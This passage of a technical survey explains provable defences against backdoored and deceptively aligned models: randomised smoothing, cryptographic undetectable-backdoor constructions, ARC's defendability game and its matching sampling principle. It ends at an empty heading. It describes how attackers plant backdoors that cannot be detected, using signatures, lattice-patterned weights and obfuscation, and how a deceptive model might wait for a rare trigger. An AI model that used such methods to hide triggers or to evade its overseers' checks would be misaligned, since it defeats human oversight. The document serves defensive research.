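Randomised smoothing gives a proof of a much weaker property, namely that a classifier's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly. Cohen and colleagues proved the standard result in 2019.

Take any classifier $f$ whose input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. Build a new classifier $g$ that adds random noise to the input many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently for each number. Suppose $f$ gives the answer $A$ on at least a share $p_A$ of noisy copies, and every other answer on at most a share $p_B$, which is smaller than $p_A$. Then $g$ answers $A$ for every input within a distance

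$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

of the original, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it. Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 2.326 and −2.326, so $R \approx 1.16$. If $f$ gives its main answer on 90% of copies and another on the remaining 10%, $R$ falls to 0.64.

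The proof works because a small move of the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The least favourable $f$ has a flat boundary between its answers, at right angles to the move. Even for that classifier, a move of 0.5 in the first example lowers the share of $A$ only from 99% to about 91%. The share falls to 50% at a distance of 1.16, and beyond that another answer could win.

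Developers have to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. If they sample 100,000 noisy copies and $f$ classifies all of them as $A$, they can say with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993. That limits $R$ to about 3.8 times $\sigma$, or 1.9 in this example. A larger $\sigma$ allows a larger $R$, but it also makes the copies harder for $f$ to classify.

The guarantee holds for any $f$, whatever its architecture or training, even one designed by an attacker. But it applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$, and it ensures only that $g$'s answer stays the same within the region. The answer may still be wrong. The region is also small. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel between 0 and 1, a distance of 1.16 is enough to change one value from 0 to 1, or all 150,528 values by about 0.003 each, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

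### Why the two methods cover different failures

Smoothing protects against small changes to an input, but a text containing the factors of RSA-2048 is not a slightly altered version of an ordinary text. There is also no obvious way to add Gaussian noise to words. Latent adversarial training can at least search for the change in activations that such a text would cause. But its gradient search may miss the worst change within the limit it sets, and the activations that the real trigger causes may lie outside that limit. The training also exposes the model to some activations that no real input could produce.

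The theorem could also apply to the later layers of a network, with the noise added to the activations. The proof would then cover the kind of change that latent adversarial training searches for, but the radius would have to be very large. In the example with the switch, the trigger moves one activation by 10, so the radius would have to exceed 10 even if no other activation changed. With 100,000 samples, that requires noise with $\sigma$ above 2.6 on every activation in the layer. If ordinary activations are around 1 in size, the noise would hide most of what the network had computed.

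## Undetectable backdoors and the weaker goal of defence

Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on trojans, which are a kind of backdoor. A backdoor is a planted change that makes a model misbehave on a secret input, called the trigger, and almost nowhere else. Their experiments measured how well particular methods removed particular backdoors. Cryptographic proofs can address what any method could achieve, by showing that detecting a backdoor would be as hard as breaking a well-studied code. These proofs suggest that defenders may be unable to tell whether a model contains a backdoor, but they might still be able to avoid acting on its answer to a triggered input.

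### What an attacker can hide

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has kept back, and the accuracy is good. But the company holds a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

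A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the algorithm can examine. A black-box detector can only run the classifier, while a white-box detector also has its weights and training data.

The black-box result covers every model. It relies on digital signatures, which use a secret key to sign messages and a public key to check the signatures. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the model's answer only if the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, and nobody can forge one without the secret key. Testers therefore can't find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Reading the weights doesn't help them find one either, though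 they might notice that the model contains a signature checker.

The white-box result is much narrower. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and then fixed, so that training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data, but supplies hidden weights that only look random. These weights follow a pattern along one secret direction, and adding a small step in that direction to an input changes the classifier's answer. Under the cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the patterned weights from truly random ones.

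| What the detector can examine | Which models | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any | Reversing some function that is easy to compute (a one-way function) |
| Weights and training data | One random hidden layer of cosine units | Finding short steps between points of a many-dimensional grid (lattice problems) |
| Weights and training data | One random hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero | Finding a fully connected group that someone hid in a random network of points (planted clique) |

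With a white-box backdoor, anyone who has an input from before and after the attacker altered it can subtract one from the other to get the key. Seeing signature-based triggers, however, does not help anyone make new ones. Signature-based backdoors also survive further training, and Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent does not change it at all.

Later work has questioned how widely the white-box result applies, and has also extended it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof compares the weights with a known random distribution, and nobody knows such a distribution for the weights of a pre-trained model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) nevertheless claims a formal guarantee for modern transformers and convolutional networks. In one of its image classifiers, the trigger made the backdoored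 network label 93% of ships as trucks, compared with 33% for the clean network. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94% to 91%, which might make a careful buyer suspicious.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that some backdoors are undetectable even with unlimited computing power. The result applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, provided that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. For any input, the holder of the backdoor's key can find a distant input with almost the same output. Such pairs also exist in honestly trained networks, but nobody can find them efficiently, so the attacker's only advantage is knowing where some of them are. The attacker can use this backdoor to make two different inputs give nearly the same output, but can't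 choose that output as the company in the bank example could.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report that the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 gives its owner less power than it seemed to, because someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than those the key provides. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still stands, but detecting this backdoor matters less. Key holders can also use backdoors to show that a model is theirs. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, propose watermarks based on this idea, but say that the proofs for the defensive uses need further study.

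### Why having the input helps

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* distinguishes static from dynamic detection. Static detection inspects a model before it is used, so it has to consider every trigger that might exist. Dynamic detection happens when someone is about to act on the model's answer to a particular input, and only has to determine whether that answer is safe to use.

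The attacker's need for secrecy also helps the dynamic defender. Ordinary testing would reveal triggered inputs if they were common, so a model with a well-hidden backdoor still answers correctly on almost all inputs. The defender can use the model's answers on other inputs to work out what the answer on the current one should be.

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a simple version of this in 2022, similar to randomised smoothing. It neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the added noise does. The defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's change can be, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change.

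### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies dynamic detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that take a string of bits and output 0 or 1, such as all the functions a certain kind of network can compute.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
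2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger, but differ from $f$ on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a new random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and run it on further inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, and must say which case it is.

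A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with high probability against every attacker, including those who know the strategy.

It matters that the attacker chooses $f$ before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one 100-bit string, and all strings are equally likely. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 on the trigger and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other random string. The two functions would differ on only two strings. Whichever function the defender received, it would output 1 on a random string unrelated to the string that came with it, so the defender could only guess.

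In the real game, the attacker must choose $f$ first, so $f$ almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger. The backdoored function must therefore output 1 there. The defender wins by flagging any input on which the function outputs 1, and a function without a backdoor would cause a false alarm only once in $2^{100}$ games.

If the attacker could also choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one input, call either of them the original, and use that input as the trigger. Choosing the trigger at random breaks this symmetry. Christiano and colleagues used a random trigger because it is simple, but it is the weakest point of the comparison with deceptive alignment.

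### How flexible the functions are

Whether the defender can win depends on how many different patterns of answers the functions can produce. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, the functions that output 1 for all numbers above some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either output for a single number, but no cutoff gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

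A class is learnable if a learner who sees enough random inputs with their correct outputs will, with high probability, find a function that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs from the same source. The VC dimension also determines how many examples the learner needs, and that number grows roughly in proportion to it.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable chance of winning is

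$$\max\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore does well exactly when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender's winning strategy is to learn the function again and compare the result with the function it was given. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 100,000. The defender draws 20,000 random inputs, records the function's output on each, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the output on the suspicious input. If the function has a backdoor, there is at most a 20% chance that the sample includes an input on which it differs from the original. If the sample includes no such input, the defender has learned from the original function's outputs, and the prediction differs from the original's output with probability at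 most 0.05%. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the function's output on it. With enough repetitions, the defender wins at least 99.85% of games.

The 0.05% figure applies because the trigger is random. A learner's guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as its training examples, and an attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input that the learner gets wrong.

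When $\varepsilon$ is too large, the defender can't infer the correct output on the trigger from the outputs on other inputs. Suppose the functions can produce every pattern of outputs on a set of ten inputs, and $\mathcal{D}$ picks one of the ten at random. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10, the attacker can flip the output on the trigger alone, and the other nine outputs carry no information about what it should have been.

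### Defenders with limited time

The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time, so the proof shows only that defence is possible in principle. If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use it instead, which makes the strategy efficient. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

Efficient defendability does not imply efficient learnability. Consider a class of $2^n$ random functions on $n$-bit strings. Any two of them almost certainly differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function that resembles the original, and the defender wins. No efficient learner can do well, because it can't use the outputs it has seen to predict the others. Christiano and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived. Their proof also assumes that every program can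 consult a shared table of random bits, or else allows functions that are too large to evaluate efficiently. They left open whether there is a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

Decision trees at least show that a defender can be much faster than any learner. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each result determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf containing the output. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and $\varepsilon = 2^{-60}$. Suppose also that the trigger reaches a leaf after $j$ checks in the original tree and $k$ checks in the backdoored one. Every input that matches the trigger on all the checked bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. These inputs make up at least $2^{-(j+k)}$ of all inputs, so $j + k$ must be at least 60, and at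 least one of the two paths has 30 or more checks.

In the original tree, a random input follows such a long path with probability at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-30}$, or about one in a million. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender only has to run the tree once, count the questions, and flag the input if there were 30 or more.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because the defender looks at how the function computed its answer and never runs it on other inputs. The idea is close to mechanistic anomaly detection, and it doesn't extend easily to more complicated functions. Thomas Read found an example among logical formulas. The original function outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1, and the backdoored one also outputs 1 on the string 11…10. The obvious way to write the backdoored formula includes a check for a long run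 of 1s, which random inputs almost never pass. But there is an equivalent formula in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. With four bits, it is

$$\big((x_1 \lor x_4 x_2)\,x_2 \lor x_4 x_3\big)\,x_3,$$

where writing two terms side by side means that both must be 1. A defender who looked for unusual inputs at each gate would find nothing wrong. The defender might do better by rewriting the formula first, but Christiano and colleagues suggest this only as a possibility.

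### Programs that hide their own structure

For general programs, the efficient defender loses. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a way to rewrite programs so that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. Cryptographers have shown how to construct iO from well-studied assumptions, though it is far too slow for practical use.

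The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to assign each input a bit that looks random to anyone without the key. The original function $f$ is an obfuscated program that computes it. After the trigger is chosen at random, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right bit for every other input but reveals nothing about the trigger's bit. The backdoored function $f^*$ is an obfuscated program that uses the punctured key on all other inputs and outputs a hardcoded wrong bit on the trigger.

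A third program, which uses the punctured key but has the right bit written into it, shows why the defender can't tell these apart. It always gives the same output as $f$, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from $f^*$ only in the bit for the trigger, and someone who has only the punctured key can't tell the right bit from the wrong one. An efficient defender therefore can't do noticeably better than guessing whether it has $f$ or $f^*$. The result covers all Boolean circuits of reasonable size, which can compute essentially whatever neural networks can.

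Here the attacker writes the function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker who can only influence the labels in the training data. If training on labelled examples produces a working backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so this attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

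Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. Under the other, it was a trigger if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
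|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

These figures are for 10,000 triggers. Under the second rule, the attacker's models partly memorised their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the defender has a representative set of triggered inputs with correct labels. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make triggers hard to collect, and that reconstructing a rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. The result still narrows the threat from obfuscation. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor gets its secret into the model some other way, for example through the weights or the random numbers used in training.

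### Getting a clean answer without finding the backdoor

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor's effects without detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs without your needing to know whether there were any. Their methods require the correct answers to have some simple structure, so that a defender can work out the answer to one question from the answers to others.

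The easiest case is a linear function, for which $h(x + r) = h(x) + h(r)$. Suppose the correct function is $h(x) = 37x$, where all arithmetic is modulo 1,000, so that only the last three digits count. A supplier provides a model $f$ that is wrong on 1% of inputs. One of them is $x = 5$, for which the model answers 999 instead of 185. The defender picks a random number $r$ and computes

$$f(x + r) - f(r).$$

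If $r = 700$, the model returns 85 for 705 and 900 for 700. The difference is −815, which is 185 modulo 1,000, so the defender gets the right answer without querying the model on 5.

The method fails only if the model is wrong on $r$ or $x + r$. Each is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 numbers, so each has a 1% chance of being a corrupted input. The chance that at least one is corrupted is therefore at most 2%, twice the corrupted fraction. This bound holds for every $x$, including one the attacker chose. If the defender repeats the calculation with 15 independent values of $r$ and takes the most common answer, the chance of a wrong result is below one in a billion.

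The same trick fails for functions of ordinary real-valued inputs in a limited region, because the shifted point may lie outside the region, and its distribution depends on the input the attacker chose. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a straight line with the suspicious input. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region, so the model is probably accurate on both. The defender draws a line through the model's answers at the two points, extends it to the suspicious input, and takes the median of the results over many such pairs. Small errors in the model's answers grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables, but the defender needs no new labelled examples, and the number of model runs doesn't depend on the number of variables.

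They extend this to polynomials, although the errors can grow much faster as the degree rises. For another family, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce a whole clean model. The defender extracts a list of the most important patterns from the suspect model, then measures each pattern's weight on trustworthy examples. If the suspect model is accurate enough on average, the attacker's choices affect neither the list nor the weights.

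This protects against a wider range of backdoors than smoothing. Smoothing queries the model on nearby inputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker could corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. Their method queries the model across the entire region.

It also reverses some of the roles in the game that Christiano and colleagues defined:

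| | Game with a random trigger | Defence without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the correct function | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input | Chance | The attacker |
| What the defender can examine | The model's full description | Only its answers |
| What the defender must produce | A verdict on whether the input is the trigger | An answer that is nearly the same whether or not there is a backdoor |

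An attacker who chooses the input is the more realistic danger. The defender assumes nothing about the model except its average accuracy, which they can check with random examples. However, the guarantee depends on a strong assumption about the task, that the correct answers are close to a linear function or something similarly simple. The methods also assume that inputs follow a known distribution, such as a uniform one.

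### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because a deceptively aligned model resembles a backdoored one. The original function corresponds to a model that behaves well on every input, the backdoored function to the deceptive model, and the trigger to an input that convinces the deceptive model that training is over. The training process takes the place of the attacker, since nobody plants this backdoor.

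Part of the analogy favours the defender. If a deceptive model misbehaved on many ordinary inputs, training would find and remove the misbehaviour. The Alignment Research Center estimates that any misbehaviour that survives must be rarer than 1 divided by the VC dimension, assuming that developers train on roughly as many examples as the model has parameters. A defender with unlimited computing power can win when the misbehaviour is this rare.

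But the trigger isn't random. A deceptive model's trigger might be the factors of RSA-2048, which no random draw from its training data would produce. If the defender trained a new model on the old one's outputs, those examples wouldn't determine how the new model should respond to the factors. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the trigger is as typical as any other input, but a deceptive model would avoid typical triggers.

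The defender may also lack a clean function to compare with. In the game, a learner that sees only ordinary inputs recovers something close to the original. In practice, training produced the deceptive model, so retraining may produce another. The Alignment Research Center worries that other ways of making a model more "normal" would have the same problem, since those methods might favour a general strategy of pursuing a goal. If developers had a reliable way to train an equally capable model that wasn't deceptive, they could use that model instead.

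Defence without detection would suit this problem better if it applied. A deceptive model would only receive questions that looked like ordinary training inputs, and nothing in them would reveal which question its answers would help to decide. But this requires a way to split a question into random ones whose answers can be combined to answer the original. This is easy for computing $37x$, but there is no obvious way to do it for deciding whether a plan to protect a diamond is honest.

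Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences. Some part of a deceptive model must detect that training is over, and that part should be active on the trigger and inactive on nearly all other inputs. The decision-tree proof supports this idea less than it seems to, because it also needs a random trigger. The defender could attribute the long path to the backdoor only because the original tree would rarely follow such a path on a random input. An honest model given the factors of RSA-2048 might also use normally idle parts, causing the same false alarms as in mechanistic anomaly detection.

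The Alignment Research Center thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated program with a punctured key. It considers a looser kind of obfuscation plausible, because people understand little of what happens inside most trained networks. Developers can watch the whole training process, which is an advantage the game doesn't give the defender. In the obfuscation proof, a defender with the original key could compute the correct bit for any input and would notice the backdoor immediately.

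The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests a version of the game in which the attacker must show the defender a record of the computation that produced the function. In another version, the attacker may choose any trigger that meets some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Other versions would limit the attacker's computing power or require the original function to come from training on a dataset. The center proposed these versions as subjects for research and did not prove that the defender can win any of them.

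## Matching the accuracy of random sampling

The obfuscation proof suggests that someone with limited time may learn nothing from a finished program except its answers. ARC's current conjecture therefore gives a mechanistic estimator a hint about how the program works. With that hint, the estimator should be at least as accurate as running the program on random inputs for the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle (MSP) and has organised its research around it since 2025.

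### Why sampling is the benchmark

The Alignment Research Center starts from a simple training scheme. One process searches for an input distribution that makes a catastrophe detector go off as often as possible, while another adjusts the model so that it goes off as rarely as possible. Both need a new estimate of the probability of catastrophe at every step. The obvious way to estimate it is to run the model on random inputs, which is slow when catastrophes are rare. Each run also includes the detector, which might be a group of AIs that investigates every output at length.

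*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* compares the alternative with bridge engineering. Engineers use physics to work out how often a bridge should fail in heat, storms and heavy traffic, instead of arguing that it is safe because bridges seldom collapse.

ARC had wanted estimates of this kind for years but had no standard for when one was good enough. Its earlier method, surprise accounting, scored explanations in bits, and Hilton says it was hard to see why any particular requirement on that score was necessary. Comparing an estimate with random sampling connects the explanation to a specific use, and anyone can check the comparison with a test or a proof.

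### A first version and its loophole

Let $M$ be an architecture and $M_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$. This network, which includes the catastrophe detector, takes a string $x$ of random bits and outputs a number whose average over $x$ is the probability of catastrophe. The first part of $M_\theta$ can be a generator that turns the bits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, so the setup is not limited to inputs that look random.

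The advice is a string $\pi$ that describes the network's structure. The estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$ takes $\theta$, $\pi$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and outputs an estimate. ARC's first version claims that every architecture $M$ has an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and that every $\theta$ has some advice $\pi$, at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, for which the following holds at every $\varepsilon > 0$:

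1. The estimator runs in time $O\big(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\big)$, which is at most a constant factor more than it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times.
2. Its squared error satisfies
$$\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$
3. It is mechanistic.

The second condition is that the estimator's squared error be at most the expected squared error of random sampling. If we average the outputs from $N$ random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of a single output divided by $N$, and here $N = 1/\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network. If the network outputs 1 on 49% of inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is about 0.25, so the squared error can be at most 0.000025. The estimate must therefore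 lie between 48.5% and 49.5%.

This version has a loophole, because $\pi$ can contain the average itself. Advice for a network with a million parameters can be about a million numbers long, and the average is only one number. The estimator would output that number and meet the first two conditions without using anything about how the network works.

### The full statement

ARC closes the loophole by requiring the estimator to handle many averages instead of one. The network now takes two inputs, a context $c$ of $n_c$ bits and a string $x$ of $n_x$ bits. The estimator has to estimate the average output over $x$ for a context drawn at random after $\pi$ is fixed. Suppose $c$ consists of 100 bits that encode how a conversation begins, and $x$ encodes the rest. There are $2^{100}$ possible beginnings, each with its own average, and advice of the permitted length could not list all these averages.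 To be useful, the advice would have to help with beginnings in general.

The version ARC stands behind claims that for every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and for every $\theta$ some advice $\pi$ with $|\pi| \le O(|\theta|)$, such that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the estimator is mechanistic, keeps to the same time limit, and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\Big].$$

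Here $|\pi|$ and $|\theta|$ are the lengths of the advice and the parameters, $\mathbb{E}_c$ is an average over all contexts, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ and $\text{Var}_x$ are the average and variance over $x$ within one context.

The claim covers every network $M$, but the estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts $c$. ARC didn't require accuracy for every $c$, because $M$ might treat $c$ as a program and run it on $x$. The estimator would then have to analyse a worst-case program without advice about it, since the advice $\pi$ can't depend on $c$.

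This concession matters for safety because a deceptive model might need only one context where the estimator is badly wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and an average variance of 0.25, an estimator could be perfect in all but one of every 40,000 contexts, and in that one estimate a probability of 0 when the true probability is 1. A smaller $\varepsilon$ allows fewer of these mistakes but takes more computation.

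Like other heuristic arguments, the advice may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. Its length is limited partly because ARC aims to build it alongside the network during training. ARC also thinks that an object with much more structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence.

The estimator also doesn't have to check that the advice is true. If someone tries many random settings of $\theta$ and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from what its structure would suggest, no short argument can explain that average, because it came from luck and selection. The advice can only be an assertion that the network is an unlucky one, and the estimator has to accept it. ARC considered a version with checkable advice, but it would give the estimator about $|\theta|$ times as much computation, where $|\theta|$ is the number of parameters. The guarantee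 therefore depends on where the advice comes from, and a deceptive network must have no influence over how it is produced.

### A circuit that uses ten of its hundred inputs

ARC illustrates the intuition behind the MSP with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Based on a simple heuristic argument, we would expect it to output 1 half the time, but the true figure is about 49%. If the $2^{100}$ outputs were independent coin flips, their average would almost certainly be within a trillionth of 50%, so the gap must have an explanation.

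One possibility is that different gates reuse the same inputs, as in the three-bit circuit where presuming independence gave 47% instead of 25%. Advice about these shared inputs would let the estimator correct its answer without running the circuit.

The other possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output. There are 1,024 ways to set them, and the circuit happens to output 1 for about 49% of these. This is unremarkable, since 1,024 coin flips often come out at least a percentage point from half. The advice includes the fact that only the first 10 bits matter, but not the 49%, which is due to chance and has no further explanation. The estimator computes the exact average by running the circuit on all 1,024 settings.

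With less time, the estimator checks as many settings as it can and counts the rest as half 0s and half 1s. If the 1,024 outputs are like coin flips, the typical errors in percentage points are as follows:

| Runs of the circuit | Random sampling | Estimator with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 |

Without the advice, the estimator would do worse than sampling. It could check 10,000 of the $2^{100}$ inputs, but would have no reason to think they revealed anything about the others, so its estimate would stay at 50%, one percentage point from the truth. Hilton's classic example of a case where an estimator needs this kind of advice is a network with a hidden backdoor.

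### What "mechanistic" rules out

Without the third condition, the MSP would add nothing new, because random sampling would satisfy the other two on average.

As in the prime factors example, a mechanistic estimator never relies on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Hilton calls this deductive rather than inductive reasoning, because the estimator has to identify the reason for a result before generalising from it.

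Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, applies the same rule to the parts of a network. If neuron A in layer 6 and neuron B in layer 8 are correlated on 100 inputs, the estimator can't assume that they are correlated in general, even if the 100 samples came from its own calculated description of layer 4 instead of from real inputs. The estimator also can't derive an elaborate new object from the network, run it on 100 samples and rely on the average. Otherwise, a network that had learned to behave well when observed could still mislead the estimator through one of these parts.

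Winer associates the term with a second, weaker property: breaking the network into pieces that can't conspire. A single neuron can't be deceptively aligned, but checking neurons one at a time would miss deception, which depends on how they interact. The pieces therefore have to be both simple and independent of one another. Many of ARC's algorithms add up terms that a clever gambler with limited computing power would consider uncorrelated.

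ARC suggests checking whether the method avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but admits that this quick test isn't quite right. A mechanistic estimator may choose at random which parts to examine, while a program that checked the first 1,000 inputs in order and extrapolated to the rest would be inductive without using any randomness.

Hilton says ARC's researchers can tell fairly confidently whether most methods are mechanistic, with few borderline cases. He concedes that they can't yet write down a definition for others to apply, and that having one would make their work much easier. Until ARC has a definition, an outsider who thinks they have proved or refuted the MSP would need ARC to agree about what counts as mechanistic.

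### Why a match might become a large lead

The MSP claims only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling, because on some networks they can do little better. In the circuit example, the estimator's advantage is smallest at 512 runs, half the number needed to determine the average, where its typical error is half that of sampling. ARC expects most problems to have a similar range of budgets in which the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling.

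Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to detect the rarest catastrophes, as the LPE example with a probability of $10^{-18}$ showed. The MSP's usefulness for safety therefore depends on whether, as ARC expects, an estimator that is never less accurate than sampling would be much more accurate on trained networks, because they have so much structure.

This is plausible, but ARC hasn't proved it. The circuit example suggests that the size of the lead depends on how much arbitrary detail remains after the structure is explained, relative to how much the estimator has time to check. Nobody has measured this for a large trained network. ARC also limits its expectation to values of $\varepsilon$ that aren't tiny.

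### One estimator for every program

The MSP covers every architecture, but proving it for a universal Turing machine would be enough to prove it for all the others. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that takes any program as part of its input and runs it. Let $U_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of running $\theta$ as a program on $c$ and $x$, with a forced stop after a million steps. If the MSP holds for this case, one estimator, given suitable advice, can match sampling on any program that stops in time.

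The universal case would imply the rest. For any other architecture $M$, someone can write a program that carries out the calculations of $M$ and attach the parameters $\theta$ to it. The combined program $\theta'$ is longer than $\theta$ only by the length of that code, which doesn't depend on the size of $\theta$. Since $U_{\theta'}$ computes the same function as $M_\theta$, the universal estimator can be applied to $\theta'$, and any advice that works there also works for $M_\theta$. The universal case would cover even architectures that nobody has invented yet, so the MSP assumes nothing about today's models, but it does assume that every program has advice good enough to match sampling, a mathematical claim like the no-coincidence principle.

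ARC has also stated a version of the claim in which the program is chosen at random and the estimator gets no advice. The estimator would still have to approach the right answer for every program as it gets more time, so it would probably have to search for structure itself. ARC calls this claim arguably bold.

That version suggests an approach to the full problem. Suppose an estimator works on random programs and fails on a particular program only when the program has unusual structure. Structure usually allows a shorter description, so the advice could be a compressed form of the program that quickly rebuilds the original. The estimator would then analyse the compressed form, which has no structure left to exploit.

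The need for speed makes this harder. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers it used are a short, complete description of the finished network, but rebuilding the network from them means repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests the right advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. He describes these ideas as half-baked.

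ARC first compared mechanistic estimators with plain random sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) conjectures more broadly that a mechanistic method can do at least as well as any estimation procedure, provided that it has a record of how training or some other process selected the parameters. The reasoning is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. The paper calls the conjecture bold because it would apply even to the rate at which one chess network beats another.

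The solved cases are much more modest. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers random versions of several mathematical problems, each corresponding to a particular choice of $M$.

### Christiano's two bets

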